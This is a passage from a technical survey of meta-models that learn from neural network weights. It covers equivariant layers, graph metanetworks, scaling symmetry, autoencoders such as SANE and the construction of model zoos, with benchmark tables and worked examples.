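| Ordinary network on the flat list of weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| The same, trained on randomly reordered copies | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, after matching the INRs' neurons | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Transformer that reads rows of weights | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| DWSNet | 85.7% | 67.1% |

The runner-up used a canonical form, and its score might have been higher with more computation. On MNIST, the matching algorithm had not completed one pass after 24 hours. The researchers then ran it on 1,000 INRs with a looser tolerance and matched the remaining INRs to the average of those 1,000.

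Randomly reordered copies helped much less here than in Atkinson's experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary networks could not even fit such data. Reordering raised their flat-list meta-model's test accuracy on MNIST from 14.5% to 21.0%, but lowered its training accuracy from 42.4% to 20.5%. Enlarging its layers from 1,000 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference to test accuracy.

NFNs reached 92.9% on MNIST, 75.6% on Fashion MNIST and 46.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues trained them on 10 INRs of every MNIST and Fashion MNIST image and 20 of every CIFAR-10 image, each from a different random start. DWSNets scored lower with fewer INRs per image, but when Navon and colleagues also used 10, DWSNets reached 75.1% on Fashion MNIST, nearly the same as NFNs.

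An INR's biases alone carry much of the information needed to classify it. Navon and colleagues tested a cut-down DWSNet that used only the part of each layer that maps biases to biases. It received the 65 biases of each INR and none of the weights, yet it classified 65.9% of the MNIST digits correctly, more than the flat-list network did with all 1,185 weights and biases. A version that used only the part that maps weight matrices to weight matrices reached 84.8%.

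DWSNets did poorly on INRs of CIFAR-10 images, although they still beat the other methods. Navon and colleagues suggest this may be because an INR is a function on the whole plane, but training constrains it only inside the image. Its behaviour outside the image is arbitrary, yet the weights reflect it just as much.

### Why the meta-models overfit

Meta-models that read INRs are still much worse than networks that take the original data as input. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, DWSNets trained on one INR per object classified 16% of objects correctly, while networks that use points on the objects' surfaces reach about 90%. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, looked for the cause of this gap.

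Their experiments suggest that the training INRs weren't varied enough. With one INR per object, DWSNets began to overfit after only 5–10% of the training steps. DWSNets also did only slightly better on new INRs of Fashion MNIST images from the training set than on INRs of new images, so much of the difficulty was in recognising the same image from a new set of weights. Respecting permutation symmetry doesn't solve this, because two training runs on the same image produce networks that differ by more than the order of their neurons.

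The researchers also held the number of training INRs at 10,000 and varied how many images they came from. DWSNets did about equally well with one INR of each of 10,000 images and with ten INRs of each of 1,000. Shrinking the meta-model, a common remedy for overfitting, did not help.

Training ten INRs per image takes a lot of computation, so Shamsian and colleagues looked for less demanding ways to add variety. The most effective was MixUp, which blends the weights and labels of two INRs in the same proportion. The neurons of separately trained networks do not correspond, so the researchers also tried reordering one INR's neurons to match the other's before blending.

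| Training data for DWSNets | ModelNet40 | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One INR per object | 16.2% | 68.3% | 39.4% |
| One INR per object, with MixUp | 27.0% | 74.4% | 41.2% |
| One INR per object, with matching and MixUp | 27.4% | 75.7% | 42.8% |
| Several INRs per object (ten, or five for CIFAR-10) | 30.3% | 76.0% | 40.6% |

MixUp gave most of the benefit of ten times as much data. Matching the neurons before blending added surprisingly little, even though a blend of two unmatched INRs usually doesn't represent a sensible picture. This suggests that MixUp works mainly by making the training examples harder to memorise. Shamsian and colleagues say that matching may instead have helped so little because their approximate matching was poor and ignored symmetries other than permutation.

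Training on INRs altered in ways that preserve their function gave mixed results. These INRs use sine as their activation function, and sin(−x) = −sin(x), so reversing the signs of one layer's weights and biases and of the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged. Training with such reversals improved accuracy on ModelNet40 and Fashion MNIST but lowered it from 39.4% to 31.0% on CIFAR-10. Shifting the biases by multiples of π, with a matching change of sign in the next layer, also preserves the function, but it cut accuracy on ModelNet40 to 4.7%. Ordinary training probably rarely produces biases that large, so the meta-model was probably trained on INRs unlike those in the test set.

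The best score on ModelNet40, 46.1%, came from a meta-model that treats the INR as a graph and was trained with ten INRs per object and several kinds of augmentation at once. This is about half the score of networks that take the object's surface points as input.

### Attention and other architectures

The layers described so far combine rows and columns by averaging. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) replaces the averages with attention, the operation a transformer uses to compute how much each part of its input should count. Letting every weight attend to every other would take a lot of computation. It would also respect too many symmetries, because it would treat the weights as an unordered collection and could not distinguish a network from one with the same weights scrambled.

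The design avoids this by comparing whole rows and columns. A row of Wₘ and a column of Wₘ₋₁ both contain one number for each neuron of layer m−1, so the layer can take their dot product. A true reordering moves the entries of both lists together and leaves the product unchanged, but shuffling only one of the lists generally changes it. The paper proves that its layer is equivariant to true reorderings of neurons and to no other shuffling of the weights. Attention also replaces the final averaging. A method built from these layers, which compresses each INR into a grid of vectors and learns by reconstructing the picture, improved on earlier INR classifiers by up to 17%. However, the computation grows with the cube of the layer width, so very wide targets require a lot of it.

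DWSNets handle only plain layered networks, and NFNs add simple convolutional ones. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends equivariant layers to other architectures, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence.

The attention layers in transformers also have symmetries. An attention layer uses one matrix to turn each input vector into a query and another to turn it into a key, then takes dot products between queries and keys. Navon and colleagues pointed out that reordering the columns of both matrices in the same way leaves these products unchanged. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, and the key matrix by the transpose of that invertible matrix's inverse, also leaves them unchanged. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) extends equivariant layers to transformer weights.

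### Adding scaling symmetry

The averaging layer does not respect scaling symmetry. Doubling the first row of the example matrix, as if the first neuron had been rescaled, changes the bottom-left output from 13 to 13.25, although the second neuron is untouched. This happens because the row, column and overall means combine weights that rescaling multiplies by different factors. For a matrix between two hidden layers, a·Wⱼₖ is the only term in the formula that respects this symmetry, and a layer with only that term could not pass information between neurons.

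Designs that respect scaling therefore need other components. They are equivariant to monomial matrices. These are permutation matrices with other nonzero numbers in place of the ones, so they reorder and rescale at the same time. *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) describes two earlier such designs, one that passes messages along a graph and one that shares coefficients, as the averaging layer does.

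*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict equivariance is more than a meta-model needs and often leaves its layers sparse. A strictly equivariant layer F satisfies F(gθ) = gF(θ) for all weights θ and every symmetry g. A quasi-equivariant layer only has to satisfy F(gθ) = g′F(θ), where g′ is also a symmetry but may differ from g. F(gθ) and F(θ) therefore still describe the same function, though their neurons may differ in order or scale.

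Such a layer multiplies the output of an ordinary equivariant layer β by a symmetry α that the meta-model computes from the weights: F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ). Since β(gθ) = gβ(θ) for every symmetry g, F(gθ) and F(θ) can differ only by a symmetry. If α varies continuously with the weights, as gradient training normally requires, it can adapt the scaling of neurons to the target but not their order, because it can't jump from one ordering to another.

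A meta-model's predictions must still be strictly invariant, and an invariant step after the quasi-equivariant layers can make them so. Tran and colleagues report that adding their layer to existing meta-models considerably improved performance on several benchmarks, with only slightly more parameters.

### What these designs can compute

A restricted layer might be unable to represent some functions that a meta-model needs. Navon and colleagues partly addressed this concern by proving that a DWSNet can approximate a relu target's computation to any desired accuracy. Their construction places a copy of the target's input x beside the first weight matrix as an extra channel. The DWSNet multiplies each weight by the matching input, sums each row, adds the bias and applies relu, then repeats these steps for the next layer. Multiplication isn't linear, so the DWSNet approximates it using several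 layers with relu between them. In principle, a meta-model could run the target on many inputs this way and base its prediction on the results.

Dayan and colleagues showed in 2026 that DWSNets, both versions of NFNs and two prominent graph-based designs can approximate exactly the same set of functions when the targets are plain layered networks of a fixed architecture with weights in a bounded range. The attention-based design matches them if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have the same bias. Dayan and colleagues argue that trained networks almost always meet this condition, and they checked it on standard pretrained networks. Their analysis does not cover designs that also respect scaling.

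The same condition matters for what the designs can predict. They can approximate any continuous property of the target's function without it, but not every property of the particular weights. A small example shows why. Take two networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. In both, all biases are equal, all weights from the input are equal, and all weights to the output are equal. The matrices between the hidden layers are:

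| Neuron in second hidden layer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

Every row and every column contains two ones, so all the means are equal, and they stay equal after any number of averaging layers. A DWSNet must therefore give the same output for both networks. The two networks compute the same function, so this is correct for any property of that function. But the matrices differ in ways a DWSNet can't detect. No reordering turns one into the other, and the rank (the number of independent rows) is 2 for A and 3 for B. If the biases were all different, they would identify the neurons, and the meta-model could track which neuron connects to which.

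Designs with equal expressive power can still differ in how well they learn. The equivalence theorem covers both versions of NFNs, but they performed differently on INRs of CIFAR-10 images. The version with more coefficients for inputs and outputs scored 75.5% on its training data and 44.1% on new INRs, while the version with fewer coefficients scored 66.0% and 46.6%.

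## Turning networks of different designs into graphs

A DWSNet learns separate coefficients for each pair of layers in its target, so one built for targets with three weight matrices has no coefficients for a fourth. Other design changes alter the target's symmetries. For example, if a network adds a layer's input to its output, reordering the neurons on one side of the addition requires the same reordering on the other, and someone has to derive new equivariant layers for this symmetry.

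Two groups turned the target network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, so that one meta-model could read networks of different designs. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) called their meta-models graph metanetworks in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*. Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) called their graphs neural graphs in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. In both designs, neurons become nodes and weights become features of the edges between them. The meta-model is a graph neural network, which applies the same learned functions at every node and edge, however many there are, so it can take in targets with different numbers of layers and neurons.

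### One step of message passing

A target network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output becomes a graph with six nodes and nine edges, one for each weight. In Kofinas and colleagues' version, each node also stores its neuron's bias.

A graph neural network updates the nodes by message passing. Each node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and computes a new state:

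new vᵢ = U(vᵢ, sum over neighbours j of M(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)),

where vᵢ is the state of node i, and eᵢⱼ is the feature of the edge from j to i. M and U are small networks that the meta-model learns. A third small network updates each edge from its own feature and the states of its two ends.

In an example worked by hand, M multiplies the sender's state by the weight, U adds the bias and applies relu, and the two input nodes have states 2 and 1.

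| Hidden neuron | Weights from the inputs | Bias | Messages | Sum plus bias | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −2, 1 | 0 | −4, 1 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2 | −1 | 2, 2 | 3 | 3 |

Listing the neurons in a different order only reorders the rows. Each neuron's edges stay attached to it, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so equivariance is automatic.

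With these choices of M and U, the new states equal the outputs of the target's hidden neurons for the input (2, 1). If the weights to the output are 1, 4 and 2 and its bias is −3, a second step gives the output node the value 1·2 + 4·0 + 2·3 − 3 = 5, which is the target's answer. Both groups showed that a graph meta-model can imitate a plain layered target in this way, with one step per layer. In normal use, nobody supplies an input, and M and U are the functions that best predict the property of interest. Messages often also travel from later layers to earlier ones.

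By default, a graph neural network would also treat input and output neurons as interchangeable. Like Zhou and colleagues, both groups prevent this by giving each input and output neuron its own marker, while all hidden neurons in a layer share one. When Kofinas and colleagues removed the markers, accuracy at classifying INRs of MNIST digits fell from 91.4% to 83.9%. The accuracy of a second version of their meta-model, a transformer in which every node attends to every other, fell from 92.4% to 77.9%. With markers, both versions beat the 85.7% that Navon and colleagues reported for DWSNets on the same INRs.

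### Encoding the other parts of a network

Convolutional layers use the same few weights at every position in an image. A graph with an edge for every use of a weight would be wasteful. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a single 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image would need 16 edges for 4 weights. Both groups instead use one node per channel (the output of one filter over the whole image), so the size of the graph does not depend on the size of the image. They handle several other components differently.

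| Component | Lim and colleagues | Kofinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | An extra node for each layer, with an edge to every neuron | A number on the neuron's own node |
| Convolution | A separate edge for each position in the filter, labelled with that position | One edge that carries the whole filter, padded with zeros to a standard size |
| Normalisation, which rescales and shifts each neuron's output | Two extra nodes for the layer, with edges to every neuron | A second copy of each neuron, joined to the first by an edge that carries the scale |
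| Residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output | Edges with a fixed weight of 1 | Edges with a fixed weight of 1 |
| Attention | Edges for the query, key and value weights, then edges for the output weights | One edge that carries a query, a key and a value weight together |

The extra bias node lets the biases in a layer exchange information in a single step. Kofinas and colleagues also label each node with its activation function, which matters when the target networks use different ones.

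Attention is the hardest component to encode correctly. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) point out in *Interfaces and Modules* that Kofinas and colleagues' encoding does not record which head a coordinate belongs to. The encoding therefore treats some exchanges between heads as harmless even though they change the network's function, which could force a meta-model to give two different transformers the same prediction. It also misses a real symmetry, since a head's values can be reordered without reordering its queries and keys. Kofinas and colleagues proposed the encoding but ran no experiments on transformers. Lim and colleagues suggest labelling the heads, which prevents the harmful exchanges, but fixed labels hide that whole heads can be swapped without changing the network's function.

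### Results on mixed collections

Lim and colleagues trained about 30,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, roughly 6,000 of each of five types: ordinary CNNs, CNNs that read the image as one long row of pixels, networks that treat it as a set of pixels, ResNets and vision transformers. The networks had between 970 and 87,658 parameters, and their accuracies ranged from 7.5% to 87.8%. The researchers compared their graph meta-model with two others that accept targets of any size. One treats the weights as an unordered set. The other, from Eilertsen and colleagues, slides filters along the flat list of weights. The scores are Kendall's tau for predicted accuracy:

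| Networks used for training | Unordered set | Flat list | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 of all widths | 0.559 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| 1,500 of all widths | 0.290 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Only the narrowest of each type | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.780 |

With 15,000 training networks, the flat list was nearly as good as the graph. The graph's advantage grew when training networks were scarce, and it was largest in the last row, where the test networks were wider than any in training, though at most twice as wide. Every type of network in that test had also appeared in training. The graph meta-model's R² fell from 0.975 to 0.768 on the wider networks, so it ranked them much better than it predicted their actual accuracies.

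In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) note that nothing in the early designs constrains their predictions for networks of unseen sizes. One problem is their use of sums. Replacing a hidden neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weights, leaves the target network's function unchanged but adds a term to every sum over that layer. Ma and colleagues rescaled the weights according to the number of inputs to each neuron and replaced sums with averages, so the prediction stays exactly the same when every hidden neuron is duplicated this way. Together with further changes, this improved transfer to wider networks on every task they tried.

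Lim and colleagues did not test per-layer statistics on their mixed collections. On the CIFAR-10 networks of the Small CNN Zoo, their best graph meta-model reached a tau of 0.938, slightly above the NFNs' 0.934.

Kofinas and colleagues did compare graphs with statistics on varied designs. They built the CNN Wild Park from 2,800 CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, saving each at many points during training to get 117,241 sets of weights. The CNNs have two to five layers and differ in width, filter size, activation function and residual connections. All the weights from one training run went into the same split, so the test set contained no later versions of networks used for training. Predictions from statistics reached a tau of 0.719, compared with 0.804 for the graph neural network and 0.817 for the transformer version.

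Part of this advantage came from information about the networks' designs. Without the labels for activation functions, the graph neural network's tau fell to 0.778 and the transformer's to 0.728, barely above the score from the statistics. Kofinas and colleagues concluded that the architecture provides crucial information for this task and that the weights alone appear insufficient. A high score on a mixed collection may therefore partly reflect knowledge of which designs tend to be accurate.

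### Message passing that respects scaling

These graph meta-models respect permutation symmetry but not scaling symmetry. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) introduced ScaleGMN, which respects both.

In the example network, if we double neuron A's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5, the messages to A become 4 and −2, its bias becomes 2, and its new state is 4 instead of 2. The message from A to the output is still 2, because 0.5 × 4 = 1 × 2. The hand-picked functions thus respect scaling, but most learned functions would not. If M added 1 to every message, doubling A's incoming weights and bias would no longer double its state.

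In general, let αᵢ be the factor that rescales neuron i. The neuron's state should then be multiplied by αᵢ, and the weight from j to i is multiplied by αᵢ/αⱼ. The product of that weight and the state of j is therefore multiplied by (αᵢ/αⱼ) × αⱼ = αᵢ, the same factor as the state of i. Messages built from such products can be added together because they all carry this factor. If everything the update function U receives is multiplied by a factor, its result must be multiplied by the same factor. In the final prediction, the factors must cancel. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues designed learnable functions with these properties and proved that, under certain conditions, ScaleGMN can simulate both a target's forward pass and the calculation of its gradients.

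With tanh or sine, the only permitted factors are 1 and −1. Accounting for even this smaller symmetry seems to help with INRs, which use sine. In the comparison that Kozyra and Bronstein compiled, ScaleGMN classified 80.5% of Fashion MNIST INRs correctly, against 74.8% for Kofinas and colleagues' transformer. On MNIST the transformer was slightly ahead, with 97.3% against 96.6%. Passing 64 learned inputs through each target helped the transformer reach these scores. On the CIFAR-10 networks of the Small CNN Zoo, ScaleGMN's tau was 0.941, against 0.935 for the transformer.

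### The cost of an edge for every weight

A plain network with L layers of d neurons has about Ld nodes and Ld² edges, so doubling its width quadruples the edges. The meta-model stores a list of numbers for each edge, and during training it must keep those lists for every step of message passing. The transformer version needs further computation because it compares every pair of nodes.

In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, a vision transformer with 21 million parameters became a graph of 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. A meta-model with more than one step of message passing needed more memory than a 64 GB GPU has, and with a single step, information reaches only neighbouring layers. On a zoo of these transformers, the plain graph meta-model reached a tau of 0.804 for predicted accuracy, compared with 0.877 for per-layer statistics. On vision transformers of unseen designs, with 2 to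 48 million parameters, it reached 0.577, compared with 0.795 for the statistics.

The paper's remedy is to process the full graph once and then merge all the neurons of each layer or attention head into one node. For the 21-million-parameter transformer, merging by head leaves 208 nodes and 363 edges, so further steps need very little memory. In the version with the best results, the first step updates each weight from the averages of its row, column and whole matrix, much as DWSNets do, instead of using message passing. This version's tau was 0.940 on the transformers of fixed design and 0.863 on the unseen designs.

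Kozyra and Bronstein use a small graph from the start. Its nodes, called interfaces, are groups of neurons or coordinates that must be reordered in the same way wherever they appear in the network. Its connections, called modules, are the operations between interfaces, such as multiplication by a weight matrix. In a transformer, every block reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, so that list is a single interface. Each attention head has two more interfaces, one for its queries and keys and one for its values, and each block has one more for its feed-forward part. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, which gives 1 + 12 × (2 × 12 + 1) = 301 interfaces. A graph of individual neurons for a transformer of this kind has about 84,000 nodes.

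A compiler derives the graph from the network's code, so nobody has to work out the symmetries by hand. The meta-model, the Universal Weight Encoder (UWE), still keeps a short list of numbers for every weight. It condenses these into one summary per interface, lets all the summaries attend to one another, and sends the results back to the individual weights. Attention between distant parts of the network takes little compute because there are few interfaces. Without this attention, the smaller UWE's tau on the main test fell from 0.71 to 0.33.

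For that test, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They used 100 designs with 0.11 to 9.1 million parameters and trained each in 12 ways, varying the learning rate and amount of data. The meta-models predicted each network's loss (a measure of error) on 20 groups of classes, for clean, blurred and noisy pictures. Tau measured how well they ranked the 12 networks *within* each unseen design, so a meta-model could not raise its score by learning which designs tend to do well.

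| Meta-model | Unseen designs in the training size range | Unseen designs larger than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kofinas and colleagues, transformer | 0.217 | did not fit |
| Lim and colleagues | 0.377 | 0.402 |
| Kofinas and colleagues, graph neural network (better of two versions) | 0.546 | 0.580 |
| UWE, 73,000 parameters | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| UWE, 3.46 million parameters | 0.797 | 0.754 |

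The training networks for these scores had at most 2.12 million parameters, while the larger test networks had 2.8 to 9.1 million. UWE's ranking held up well on networks up to about four times as large as any in training. However, the comparison does not include per-layer statistics, the baseline that beat plain graph meta-models in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. Kozyra and Bronstein trained each meta-model only once, and the target networks all came from one family of designs and were trained on one set of images.

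Training a meta-model of about 0.2 million parameters on a transformer with 10 million parameters took 3.8 GiB of memory with UWE, 20.6 GiB with Kofinas and colleagues' graph neural network and 37.8 GiB with Lim and colleagues' meta-model. However, UWE took about three times as long as the graph neural network to train on the smaller designs. UWE could complete a training step on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on one 80 GB processor. That experiment used random weights and made-up labels, so it tested only whether the computation fits in memory. The compiler rejects some common components, including the rotary embeddings that many current language models use to represent word order.

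### From one design to another

*CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) uses graphs to transform weights instead of predicting properties. It takes a trained network and the starting weights of a smaller one, and returns better starting weights for the smaller network. The smaller network (the student) then learns to imitate the outputs of the larger one (the teacher), a procedure called distillation. The new starting weights are meant to shorten this training.

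Any good set of student weights has many equivalent reorderings, and the teacher's weights don't determine which one to use, so CrossGMN needs the student's starting weights to fix the order. The result should be invariant to reorderings of the teacher's neurons and equivariant to reorderings of the student's. To meet both requirements, CrossGMN places the two networks in one graph. When it joins a hidden layer of the teacher to a hidden layer of the student, it connects every teacher neuron to every student neuron in those layers, since any smaller set of connections would depend on the order of the neurons. It joins each input and output only to its counterpart in the other network.

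Dayan and colleagues compared CrossGMN's starting weights with the best ones they could get by pruning the teacher. When they shrank MNIST INRs from two hidden layers of 32 neurons to a single layer of 16, distillation from CrossGMN's weights took 8.89 times fewer steps in the median case, although 13% of students failed to reach the required quality within the allotted steps. Shrinking both layers to four neurons gave a median speedup of 4.10 times, and 35% of students failed. For INRs of 3D shapes, the speedup ranged from 1.11 times when the width was halved to 6.85 times when two of the four hidden layers were removed.

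A CrossGMN trained only on MNIST INRs also sped up distillation for Fashion MNIST INRs, by up to 3.78 times. Another CrossGMN accepted CIFAR-10 classifiers of several designs as teachers, including designs it had not been trained on, but it always produced weights for the same student design.

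## Autoencoders trained on collections of models

Most of the meta-models described so far learn one property at a time, from networks labelled with that property. An autoencoder learns from the weights alone. Its encoder compresses a network's weights into a short vector, the embedding, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the weights from that vector. Researchers can then freeze the encoder and use labelled networks only to fit a simple predictor from the embeddings to each property.

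Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained autoencoders of this kind on several model zoos. The title is their name for the embeddings.

### Reconstruction and contrast

The encoder and decoder are transformers, and each input vector holds the weights of one neuron or filter. Training combines two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the rebuilt ones. The contrastive loss compares altered copies of networks, called views. The researchers make two views of each network by reordering its neurons and sometimes overwriting a random stretch of its weights with zeros. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

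−log( exp(sᵢⱼ/T) / sum over all other views k of exp(sᵢₖ/T) ),

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and T is a constant. The loss is small when the two views of a network have similar embeddings and views of different networks do not.

For example, two networks give four views. Suppose one view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and −0.2 to the other network's two views. With T = 1, the fraction is 2.46/(2.46 + 1.11 + 0.82) = 0.56 and the loss is 0.58. If the similarity to the partner were only 0.1, the loss would be 1.01.

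Schürholt and colleagues ran their tests on 1,000 networks, each with 100 weights, that classify 4 × 4 pictures of Tetris shapes. When trained without altered copies, the autoencoder rebuilt the weights of test networks with an R² of 0.49. Training with reordered copies raised this to 0.73, and adding erasures raised it to 0.84.

Training an autoencoder with both losses, instead of reconstruction alone, made its embeddings better for predicting a network's accuracy but made reconstruction worse. The R² of a linear predictor of accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while the R² for reconstructing the weights fell from 0.96 to 0.84. One likely reason is that exact reconstruction requires the embedding to record the order of the neurons, which has no effect on accuracy.

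On the four collections of the Small CNN Zoo, a linear predictor of accuracy reached an R² of 0.91 to 0.96 with the embeddings and 0.79 to 0.83 with per-layer statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues had reached at least 0.98 with such statistics by using boosted trees, although the two tests used different checkpoints. Much of the embeddings' advantage may therefore come from presenting the information in a form that a linear predictor can use.

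Transfer between collections was poor for a harder property, the generalisation gap (a network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy). Kendall's tau was 0.35 to 0.56 within a collection and −0.04 to 0.39 across collections. The embeddings beat both raw weights and statistics in only six of the twelve transfers.

### How researchers build a model zoo

In most zoos, the image set and the architecture stay fixed and the training settings vary. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, published 27 zoos built this way, with 50,360 networks in total. They used eight image sets and three architectures: a CNN with about 2,500 weights, one with about 11,000, and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million. For the CNNs they made three versions of each zoo:

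| Version | Training settings | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | One combination | 1,000 different seeds |
| Random seeds | A grid of combinations | Ten newly drawn seeds for each combination |
| Fixed seeds | The same grid | The same ten seeds for every combination |

The grid covers most of the settings that vary in the Small CNN Zoo, including the learning rate and the method for choosing starting weights. The ResNet-18 zoos vary only the random seed.

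Reusing seeds creates a shortcut for predictors. Networks with the same seed and initialisation method start from identical weights, and small networks often stay close enough to those weights to be recognisable after training. In the MNIST zoo, a linear predictor given the raw weights identified which of four initialisation methods a test network used with 94.3% accuracy when seeds were fixed and 42.6% when they were random. With per-layer statistics instead of raw weights, accuracy was about 80% and 78%, so the shortcut made little difference.

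Checkpoints cause a similar problem. Most runs in these zoos provide 51 sets of weights, one from the start and one after each of 50 passes through the data. These are not independent examples, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and accuracy. If pass 30 of a run were in the training set and pass 31 in the test set, a meta-model could score well just by recognising the run. Schürholt and colleagues therefore assigned whole runs to the training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets.

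The number of training runs is also a better measure of a zoo's size than the number of checkpoints. Han and colleagues list the collection Eilertsen and colleagues built in 2020 as having 320,000 networks, but these are checkpoints from 16,000 runs.

Even with a correct split, including many checkpoints makes accuracy easier to predict. Accuracy rises during training, so a meta-model can predict much of it by distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones. In the ResNet-18 zoo for CIFAR-10, final accuracies average 92.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but a linear predictor using per-layer statistics reached an R² of 0.968 for accuracy across checkpoints and 0.996 for the number of passes completed. Most of the variation in accuracy that it explained was presumably between earlier and later checkpoints, rather than between better and worse networks.

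Labelling the models in these zoos takes little extra work. The researchers choose the training settings, so they only need to record them. They also measure accuracy and loss on the training, validation and test images after every pass through the training data, and they get the generalisation gap by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy.

Training the networks in a zoo takes far more computation than training an autoencoder on them. In the 2021 experiments, a zoo of networks with 100 weights took one to two days to create on half of a 16-GPU machine. A zoo of 1,000 CNNs with 2,464 weights took 10 to 12 days, while training and testing an autoencoder on it took about one day on a single GPU. Storage becomes a problem with larger networks. At four bytes per weight, 51 checkpoints of each of 1,000 ResNet-18s would fill about 2.3 terabytes.

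### SANE: reading a network in windows

The 2021 encoder took in a whole network at once, so it needed more memory for larger networks and could read only one architecture. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, addressed both limits with SANE, short for Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings. It works as follows:

1. The researchers standardise the weights of each layer. They then align each network with a single reference network, by reordering its neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the reference weights. They choose the order using a run's last checkpoint and apply it to all the others.
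2. They write each layer as a matrix with one row per neuron or filter, and cut the rows into weight tokens of equal length, padding with zeros where necessary. For example, a layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels, has 64 rows of 576 weights. With 288 weights per token, it becomes 128 tokens. Each token comes with its position in the network, the number of its layer and its position within that layer.
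3. During training, the autoencoder receives random windows of consecutive tokens. For a ResNet-18, a window is typically 256 of about 50,000 tokens. The encoder turns each token into 128 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the token from them.
4. The loss again combines reconstruction, which now ignores the padding, with contrast. One view of a window comes from the aligned network and the other from a reordered copy.
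5. To read a trained network, SANE encodes all its windows in turn, with some extra tokens on either side for context, and averages the embeddings of all the tokens. A linear predictor then estimates the property from the resulting 128 numbers.

The average has the same length for every network, so SANE can in principle compare networks of different sizes and designs. In the 2024 experiments, however, it was trained on one architecture at a time.

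Alignment made the weights much easier to compress, cutting the reconstruction loss on test networks from 0.167 to 0.082. Varying the window size from 32 to 2,048 tokens made no substantial difference to training loss. The researchers suggest that even 2,048 tokens may be too few to provide useful context in a ResNet, or that context may matter less than they had assumed.

### SANE against simple statistics

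The table compares linear predictors that used SANE's embeddings with ones that used per-layer statistics. The scores are R² on test networks.

| Zoo | Accuracy, statistics | Accuracy, SANE | Generalisation gap, statistics | Generalisation gap, SANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNNs | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| SVHN, small CNNs | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10, medium CNNs | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.772 |
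| STL-10, medium CNNs | 0.919 | 0.305 | 0.858 | 0.307 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

SANE did clearly worse than the statistics on the CIFAR-10 CNNs and far worse on those trained on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Schürholt and colleagues' conclusion that SANE matches the statistics is therefore too generous. The STL-10 result appears only in the paper's appendix.

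Averaging the token embeddings accounts for part of the gap. When the predictor received each token's embedding separately, its R² for accuracy on the CIFAR-10 CNNs rose from 0.885 to 0.947, still below the R² obtained from the statistics. This version also loses SANE's main advantage, because the predictor's input grows with the network.

The ResNet-18 results show that SANE can handle networks with 11 million weights, but they are a weak test of how well it reads a network's properties from those weights. Only the seed varies between training runs in the ResNet-18 zoos, so a predictor can do well by estimating how far training had progressed.

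The researchers also applied a SANE trained on Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18s to public ResNets and VGGs (an older CNN design) of various sizes. They measured how widely the embeddings of each layer's tokens were spread, and found the average spread was higher in more accurate networks. But deeper networks were generally more accurate, and greater depth also raised the average spread, so the measure may have reflected size rather than quality.

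SANE's decoder can also generate weights for new networks, and its advantage over earlier methods was much clearer there than in reading.

### Zoos of transformers and other large networks

Two zoos from 2025 contain networks closer to those in current use. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, followed the usual practice of training a general network and then fine-tuning it. They trained ten vision transformers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, seven using the labels and three using a contrastive task without them. They then fine-tuned each one in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, varying the learning rate, the optimiser, the design of the output layer and the seed. This gave 250 networks in total, with checkpoints from many stages of training.

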